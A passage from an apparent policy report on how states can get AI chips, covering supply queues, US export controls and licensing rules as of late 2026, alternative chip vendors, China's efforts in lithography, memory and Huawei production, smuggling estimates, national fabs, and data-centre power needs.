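A state needs a modest number of chips for every target except competing at the frontier. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. A state that wants to follow the frontier with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 5% of that quarter's TPUs, and one that wants 300,000 would need 15%. A state that wants 6 to 7 million, to compete at the frontier, would need roughly all of Broadcom's TPU shipments for nine months or longer. The world therefore makes plenty of chips for a state that wants to follow the frontier, and the difficulty is getting them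 on time.

Large buyers secure memory by committing early. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. A memory maker that expands on its own risks an idle plant if the boom ends. A customer that pays for the line takes on part of that risk and can ask for a guaranteed share of the output in return. Hyperscalers can make this offer because they expect to buy chips every year, and those that design their own chips can use the memory directly. A government with a single order for $5 billion of equipment can't offer much in comparison, and it has no use for a stock of HBM unless a chip designer agrees to use it in their chips.

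Paying a higher price is of limited help in getting chips. TSMC has reportedly considered raising CoWoS packaging prices by 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Memory makes up about two-thirds of a chip's component costs, so packaging is at most a third, and the increase would add less than 7% to the total. Most states that can afford the chips could afford that too, but they lack a reserved place in the queue. A government would therefore do better to sign a contract for several years of deliveries, perhaps jointly with other governments, than to offer a premium on one batch.

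A state could also settle for older chips, which are easier to get. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents understates what it would lose, because running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain computing power, which suggests that newer chips are better at this work than their peak speed implies. The remaining option is to rent from a hyperscaler that already has the chips, which is the fastest way to start but gives the state the least control.

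### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Countries normally control exports from their own territory. The United States also controls some goods made abroad, through its foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. TSMC's advanced factories use American machines for etching, coating and inspection, and designers lay out the chips with American software. An AI chip shipped from Taiwan to Brazil is therefore subject to American export law even if it never enters the United States. Whether it needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

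The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. Its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China date from 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Since November 2023, companies with headquarters in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, have needed a licence wherever they operate. In December 2024, BIS again extended its controls on foreign-made items (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, 2024).

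In the same period BIS tried to approve sales more quickly. From October 2024 a foreign data centre could apply for approval in advance and, once approved, its suppliers no longer needed a licence for each shipment. The host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS tried to regulate AI chip exports worldwide with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. About 18 close allies could buy with few limits, and arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Everyone else fell into the middle tier, where the basic national allowance was about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. By the earlier arithmetic, that would be enough to run open-weight models for 20 million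 regular users, but only half of what a state needs to follow the frontier at even the smallest scale.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). They never had to, because industry and allied governments protested and the Trump administration announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally repeal the rule, which left exporters unsure for 18 months about which parts still applied. BIS had to confirm in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the suspension had never covered this requirement because it was older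 than the Diffusion Rule.

### The rules at the end of 2026

A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington can therefore extend the licensing requirement to another country by adding it to a list, and it added five in November.

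| Buyer | What American rules require in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Most European countries, Japan, South Korea, Mexico | No licence on account of the country itself |
| Gulf states, Vietnam and others on older control lists | A licence |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | A licence, unless the recipient or user is an American company |
| China | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200; refusal expected for stronger ones |
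| Chinese companies in other countries | A licence, with refusal expected |

Under the exception for American companies, Microsoft can bring chips into a data centre in São Paulo if the exporter reports the shipment, while a Brazilian public agency has to apply for a licence to buy the same chips. The rule therefore favours the data centres that the host government controls least, though BIS says it added the five countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China. Of the two countries whose training budgets Malagon and colleagues studied, Brazil now needs permission and Mexico does not.

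Even an ally that needs no licence has to watch who uses its machines. For years a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to import, because BIS had decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule requires a licence for chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries.

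BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values and scores about 16,000, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s,

fewer chips than SK Telecom used to train A.X K1. Linked data centres count as one, and the control still applies if the chips change hands or the operator later takes on new customers. A government that hoped to cover part of its costs by renting spare capacity to a large Chinese company now needs American approval.

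Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If some of that capacity goes to other buyers, states near the front of the queue would benefit from a rule aimed at China.

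An export licence can limit how many chips a buyer gets and impose conditions on the purchase. In November 2025, for example, the US Commerce Department allowed G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, from Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is equivalent to somewhat under 100,000 H100s, roughly the size of the smallest machine that could follow the frontier.

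The US government also wants American companies to sell AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme in which groups of these companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The companies can receive government loans and guarantees for these packages, which must still comply with the export rules. A country short of money or expertise could get working AI sooner this way, but it would then depend on American suppliers for the models and applications as well as the chips.

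US policy on chip exports to China has both loosened and tightened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before they leave the country. Nvidia has nevertheless stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

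No general law gives American buyers priority over foreign ones. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first refusal on chips bound for China and other countries of concern. Faisal reports that it was dropped from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The January 2026 conditions bring back much of the idea, but only for sales to China. German and Japanese buyers are at no legal disadvantage to American ones, though they still have to compete with hyperscalers that reserved their chips long before.

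Congress may soon make some of these controls law. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed three chip bills for the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Of the three, the Chip Security Act would affect friendly buyers most, because it would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips anywhere abroad.

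### Would another chip help?

Nvidia isn't the only seller, so a state might hope to avoid both the queue and the licence by buying from someone else.

| Chip | Availability | Software | Who can stop the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct | For sale, but needs the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips | Runs the common AI tools through AMD's open-source ROCm, with more work than on Nvidia | AMD and Washington |
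| Google TPU | Mostly for rent in Google's cloud | Google's JAX, or an adapted version of PyTorch | Google and Washington |
| Cerebras | For sale or rent; needs neither HBM nor CoWoS | Cerebras's own compiler | Cerebras and Washington |
| Huawei Ascend | Few exports, because Chinese customers want more than Huawei can make | Huawei's CANN, with considerable work to move existing programs | Huawei and Beijing; Washington can penalise users |

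Software used to be the main reason to stay with Nvidia, because researchers have built their programs on its CUDA system since 2007. It is a weaker reason now. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's, so a strong team can reach the frontier without depending on CUDA. But a ministry with ten engineers needs a model to run on the day the model arrives, and Nvidia's chips are usually the safest choice for that. AMD is a reasonable second option for a state that only wants to run popular open-weight models, because the common tools for serving them support its chips.

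Buying from AMD only partly avoids the queue, because AMD depends on the same suppliers as Nvidia. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). The bank attributes this to demand for processors that support AI agents, so some of AMD's extra capacity may go to those processors rather than to the accelerators a state would want.

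Cerebras is the more interesting exception. It makes each processor from a whole wafer and puts the memory on the wafer itself, which avoids both of the scarcest components. But its current processor has only 44 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need 32 of them just to store its parameters, compared with 18 H100s. OpenAI has also booked 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028, so there is a queue for these too.

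A state cannot avoid the licence by switching between these American companies. They all have their chips made at TSMC, and the export rules are based on performance, regardless of brand, which is why BIS names the MI325X alongside the H200 in its January rule. Buying from several of them protects a state against one company's delays or prices, but not against the US government restricting exports.

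Only Huawei's chips avoid that dependence, but Huawei has few to spare for export, and they need much more electricity for the same work, as the Horinger site shows. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export law, saying they were probably designed or made with American technology. A state that bought them could put its access to American chips at risk before it had enough Chinese ones to replace them.

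### The arguments over the controls

Supporters of the controls see computing power as the part of AI that the United States can most easily deny to a rival. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop buyers from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions on physical shipments. Scissors and Wong (2026) argue in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China to exploit, and they want Congress to act. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports all three bills in the defence package and wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

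The shortage makes their argument stronger because, while memory and packaging are scarce, each H200 sold to China uses 141 gigabytes of HBM that could have gone into another customer's chip. The 2024 HBM restrictions show that controls can change who gets the components, since China went from being a major buyer to having almost no access within months.

Export controls haven't kept Chinese developers far behind, though, if Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind the best public models in December 2026. Supporters can reply that the controls had many gaps. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad until November, as *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes, and smugglers brought in many more. The next year or two will be a better test, if BIS enforces the new rule.

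Nvidia has been the most prominent critic of the controls. Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. On this view, selling China somewhat older chips keeps its developers dependent on American technology and deprives Huawei of customers. BIS accepted at least part of this argument when it reopened H200 sales, citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest, and it and AMD were still lobbying against the defence bill's chip provisions in September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. By December Huang seemed to have changed position. Jim Banks, the senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, complained at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier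 bill and now supported it.

The disagreement is about what Chinese chipmakers would have done without the controls. If Beijing was determined to replace Nvidia anyway, selling more Nvidia chips to China would have given Chinese developers extra computing power and delayed Huawei only slightly. If Chinese companies would have kept buying the better foreign chip, the controls created a competitor that might otherwise have stayed small. China had subsidised its chip industry for years before 2022, which supports the first view. But losing Nvidia's best products gave private Chinese companies a reason to join the effort, which subsidies alone had not done.

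Other governments complain instead that they can't plan around the rules. Between January 2025 and November 2026 Washington adopted a worldwide licensing scheme, abandoned it, loosened restrictions on sales to China and added five countries to the licensing list. BIS announced the last change on 16 November and put it into force three days later, with a short grace period for shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster finds the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier data centre arrangements open to dispute, so operators who thought they were complying may now face questions. A large data centre takes years to plan and fill, so a buyer in Singapore or Brazil that ordered its chips in 2025, when it needed no licence, may have to apply for one before the last of them arrives.

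Woodward and Rogoyski argue that foreign access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days. Chips are less exposed, because only new deliveries depend on current export rules. A cautious government would therefore take delivery early, keep spares, and specify in its contracts who bears the loss if the US refuses an export licence. The more often the rules change, the more attractive a supplier outside American control becomes, even if its chips are slower.

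## Making the chips at home: what China's attempt shows

A state that doesn't trust the queue for chips or American licences could try to make its own chips. China is the best test of how far that can go. It has faced broad American controls on chips and chipmaking machines since 2022, and it can put more money, engineers and customers into the effort than any other challenger. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. They are roughly four years behind Nvidia's, and only about one in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

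### Printing fine circuits without EUV

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and on its numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light its optics gather:

narrowest line = k × λ ÷ NA.

The factor k covers everything else about the process. It can't fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is typical of demanding production work. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They also use immersion, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35 and lets them print lines about 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so a standard EUV machine can print lines about 12 nanometres wide even with a numerical aperture of 0.33. The wires on a "7 nm" chip are about 20 nanometres wide (the name is a trade label, not a measurement), so EUV can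 print them in one exposure but DUV can't.

CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* ranks EUV among the most complex engineering achievements in history. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes how a powerful laser in ASML's machines hits 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the hot tin gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of it, which leaves less than 3% after ten mirrors. A machine with a weak light source therefore prints wafers too slowly to be worth running. ASML's newest model weighs 150 tonnes and costs $350 million.

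Chinese manufacturers can't buy EUV machines, so they expose the same layer several times with DUV, a technique called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the machine prints every second line, the fab etches those lines into the wafer and coats it again, and the machine prints the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, the fab prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides and removes the original lines, which leaves two lines of film for each line printed. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7 nm-class chips this way on DUV machines bought from ASML.

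Every extra exposure takes up machine time, so a fab needs more machines to make the same number of wafers. Each exposure also has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer. ASML's best immersion machine keeps the alignment error to 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In December 2025 the Chinese state lithography firm SMEE won a contract for a scanner with an alignment error of 15 nanometres. That scanner is for coarser layers, but 15 nanometres is most of the width of a wire on a 7 nm chip.

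Misalignment and extra processing lower the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yield on 7 nm chips below 50%, against 90% for TSMC. AI chips suffer more than phone chips because they are bigger. If defects fall at random with density D, the chance that a piece of silicon of area A escapes all of them is

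yield = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70% implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 35% of 400-square-millimetre pieces would work, 18% of 665-square-millimetre ones and 12% of 800-square-millimetre ones. Huawei built its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. On these figures, the smaller pieces double the working silicon from each wafer but leave each chip less room for circuits. Low yields also affect what SMIC chooses to make. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Ascend chips got only a small part of SMIC's capacity because phone processors were better business.

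SMIC's circuits are also coarser than TSMC's. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a twofold lead until at least 2030.

### Why memory is a separate obstacle

A country could master lithography and still be unable to make a competitive AI chip, because the chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is hard to make for other reasons. Manufacturers grind memory chips down to about 50 micrometres thick, etch deep holes through them and fill the holes with copper to carry signals between layers. They then stack and join eight or more of these chips. One bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack, so taller stacks are more likely to fail.

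CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, was only beginning to make HBM in quantity in 2026, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. Before the American restrictions of December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

Huawei has adapted its chips to the shortage. When a model reads a prompt, it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory. When it writes an answer, it has to fetch its parameters again for every few tokens, so memory speed limits how fast it can write. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, uses a slower but more plentiful kind of memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT uses HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second, which makes it better at writing answers. But even the 950DT has only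 half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI modelled Huawei's production in September 2026. It estimated how much memory of each kind Huawei could get and worked out how many chips that memory could supply.

| Chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile |
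| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's total of 1.5 million chips agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what the company expected to ship, and is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for the year are equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing power. The mix of chips is uncertain, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative, but even at the favourable end of Epoch's range, Huawei's share is only 6%.

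For later years, Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will set aside 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, rising to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 65 to 75% of CXMT's HBM, since other Chinese chip designers need some, and that it takes five months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is very uncertain, but Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's throughout the range.

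The reason for the gap changes over those years. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the gap is still about 100 times. More memory would therefore help Huawei a great deal now and much less later, when the speed of each chip becomes the main problem.

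The 1% figure understates Huawei's position in some respects. It leaves out the 950PR, which might also contain only Chinese memory. Including it would raise Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. The figure also compares peak arithmetic speed. If memory speed is compared instead, Huawei's share using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300, in which case the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

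Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips before the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Data moving between distant chips crosses shared links that can become congested, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most data moving between nearby chips. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. But more Chinese developers now use Ascend and report its faults, and Nvidia's software improved the same way.

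In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits so that a 5 nm-class process could match the density of a much finer one. Stacking suits China, which has a strong packaging industry and can still import most of the necessary bonding machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack circuits made with a denser process two years earlier.

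Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go into HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, no more than 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Nvidia's output is a high standard, however. Huawei's 2026 output is about three times what even the larger version of a follower's programme needs. But a Chinese developer that wanted to compete at the frontier would need seven or eight years of output at that level.

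### Horinger, smuggled chips and rented ones

Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, which uses these chips in bulk, reached 81,000 H100-equivalents when its third building started up in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis at 1,112,000 that month, so Horinger had about 7% as much computing power before Colossus 2 grew further. In August 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world had about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

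Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 had cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent by August. China can build large AI data centres with Huawei's chips, but they cost about two and a half times as much for the same peak speed and use more electricity.

Even Horinger owes part of its capacity to gaps in the embargo, so it doesn't prove that China can do without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI believes the site runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. TSMC made the processor silicon for many of these chips before it discovered that orders from a company called Sophgo were ending up with Huawei, and a teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

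Smuggling is another of those gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to reach its middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. The first starts with reported cases of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is an American indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI discounts the total for allegations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find 10% to 80% of all smuggled chips, and gets about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

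The agreement between the two is only partly reassuring, because both rely in part on the same newspaper investigations. Most of the allegations also remain unproven in court. If the middle estimate is right, by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in three-quarters as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

Chinese companies probably got even more computing power by renting it abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from all channels at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

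| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggled chips is lower than Epoch AI's but well within Epoch AI's range. The estimate for rented chips is the least certain, and the US rule of November 2026 is meant to cut off much of that supply. Chinese chips make up about a third of the total, and many of them contain silicon or memory from Taiwan and South Korea.

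The success of Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is good evidence that a developer can stay close behind the leaders with much less compute, but weak evidence that China's own chips are good enough. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware.

This may be changing. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If that is true, Chinese chips can now handle a large training run, though the cluster is probably weaker than the 100,000 H100-equivalents used to train Grok 4.

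### Signs that China is moving faster than expected

The strongest evidence against the pessimists comes from lithography. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing China's first immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned about five for 2026 and 20 for 2027, and the first were to go to SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and CXMT. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

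Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast may still prove right. ASML installs about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, and 20 would be 15% of that. The first Chinese machines are for testing on production lines. Aishengna has absorbed the team behind an earlier prototype, which the Financial Times compared to an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published the new machine's speed or accuracy. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase noted that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield and reliability over thousands of wafer runs, which a handful of new machines can't demonstrate.

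China's record also gives reason for caution. SMEE announced a 28 nm-class immersion machine in 2023 but never deployed it. In an interview for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, recalled a similar Chinese announcement some years earlier and had yet to hear of that machine in mass production.

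Reports differ on how much of China's lithography machines is made domestically. SMEE says that domestic suppliers provide over 90% of the key components in its systems for printing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts of the new immersion machines come from Japan, and that late deliveries limit production to about five in 2026. Both could be true, since the best scanner SMEE ships is an older, simpler kind, and a count of components gives no extra weight to those that are hardest to make. Fabs also need the right chemicals, and James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, puts the Chinese share of the light-sensitive coating for immersion machines below 1%.

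Even a mediocre Chinese scanner would be valuable if it worked reliably. China's advanced chips all come from machines that ASML has already installed there, and the MATCH Act before Congress would ban companies from servicing them. Chinese fabs already keep older ASML machines running with independent engineers and grey-market parts. If that support failed, a domestic machine, even a slow one, would let them keep producing chips. It would also help the memory maker CXMT, because memory production uses DUV too.

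China has done much better with other chipmaking equipment than with lithography. Chinese firms supplied 35% of the equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition but only 18% in lithography. The government now requires at least half the equipment in new capacity to be Chinese, so domestic toolmakers have customers even when their machines are worse. Even so, in March 2026 a founder of SMIC and the heads of three other Chinese chip companies called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

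EUV is much further off. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype light source that produced just over 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A machine with 2.5% as much light would need roughly 40 times as long for each exposure. 华尔街见闻's *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年* reports that staff at the company's stand said 90% of the system was Chinese and mass production was three to five years away. Experts interviewed by Jo doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years, because the mirrors, the wafer stage and everything else have to work with the source.

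A larger state programme may be closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. The programme reportedly has over 3,000 researchers. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers didn't start volume production with EUV until about 2019. China can go faster than ASML did because it knows what works and has hired people who have done it, but it would have to go more than twice as fast to meet even the 2030 date. The timing of the first exposed wafer will help show whether it can.

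### Building a fab when nobody is stopping you

Most states can buy chipmaking technology that China can't, and Japan has gone furthest with this advantage. Rapidus, a company that eight large Japanese firms founded in 2022 with government backing, licensed a 2 nm-class process from IBM and sent its engineers to New York State to learn it. It installed its first ASML EUV machine in December 2024 and had working test transistors by July 2025. Rapidus had used EUV to print circuits in under three years, which China's 3,000 researchers had not managed. It succeeded mainly because ASML was allowed to sell it the machine.

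Rapidus has made test transistors, but it is far from running a profitable factory. It planned to start volume production in 2027 and expected to need about 5 trillion yen, or over $30 billion. It still has to reach a good yield and win customers from TSMC, and any AI chip it makes will need memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

Europe has been less ambitious. Its main new project is ESMC in Dresden, a joint venture in which TSMC holds 70% and Bosch, Infineon and NXP 10% each. Germany is contributing €5 billion. The plant is meant to serve carmakers and industrial firms from about the end of 2027, and its processes are several generations too old for a competitive AI chip. Intel had planned a leading-edge factory in Magdeburg, with about €10 billion in German subsidies, but cancelled it in July 2025.

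| | SMIC | Rapidus | ESMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest process | 7 nm class | 2 nm class | 12 nm class |
| Main imports | ASML's DUV machines | IBM's process, ASML's EUV machines | TSMC's process, ASML's DUV machines |
| Volume production | Under way | Planned for 2027 | Planned for late 2027 |

Neither project would give its host country AI chips of its own in the near future. A smaller state also runs into a problem that China doesn't have, which is that it needs very few wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 of the largest pieces of silicon that a lithography machine can print. If 40 of them work, they make 20 chips like Nvidia's B200, which has two such pieces and is worth about 2.5 H100s. Each wafer then yields 50 H100-equivalents. The 100,000 that a state needs to follow the frontier would take

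100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 wafers.

A plant of ESMC's planned size, 40,000 wafers a month, could make those chips in a day and a half. Even the 6 to 7 million chips needed to compete at the frontier would take it little more than three months. A national fab therefore has to sell most of its output to other customers, in competition with TSMC. China can order its companies to buy Chinese chips, and its market is big enough to support several manufacturers that way, but few other states could do the same.

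A fab also changes a state's dependence on foreign suppliers more than it reduces it. The state no longer has to import finished processors, but it has to import the machines, their spare parts, the chemicals and the memory. China's experience suggests that a fab still helps in a dispute, because SMIC has gone on making advanced chips for years with machines it bought before the rules tightened. A country that expects an embargo in the 2030s might reasonably pay for a fab, but it would need to install the machines while it could still buy them.

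A state that mainly wants AI capacity would get more for its money by buying chips than by building a fab. At $50 million per thousand H100-equivalents, the $30 billion that Rapidus expects to need would install about 600,000, twice as many as the larger version of a follower's programme requires. If the state had a place in the queue for chips, it could have them running before a new fab produced its first chip.

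## Finding power and a site in time

A state that has a delivery date for its chips still needs a site with enough power to run them. Getting a large site running takes two to four years in most countries, so a state that starts looking when the chips are on their way will have to store them. Governments have more control over this wait than over the wait for chips, because much of it comes from their own grids, planning rules and utilities.

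### What a site needs and what takes longest

An AI data centre needs firm power, meaning power available every hour of the year. It can get this from the grid, which requires transformers and often a new transmission line, or from on-site generators. It also needs land, cooling, fibre-optic links, permits for construction and air pollution, and usually some water.

An ordinary data centre can rarely substitute for a purpose-built AI site. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, and Nvidia's standard rack draws over 100. AI chips also start and stop work together, which can swing the load by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The site therefore needs batteries to smooth its demand.

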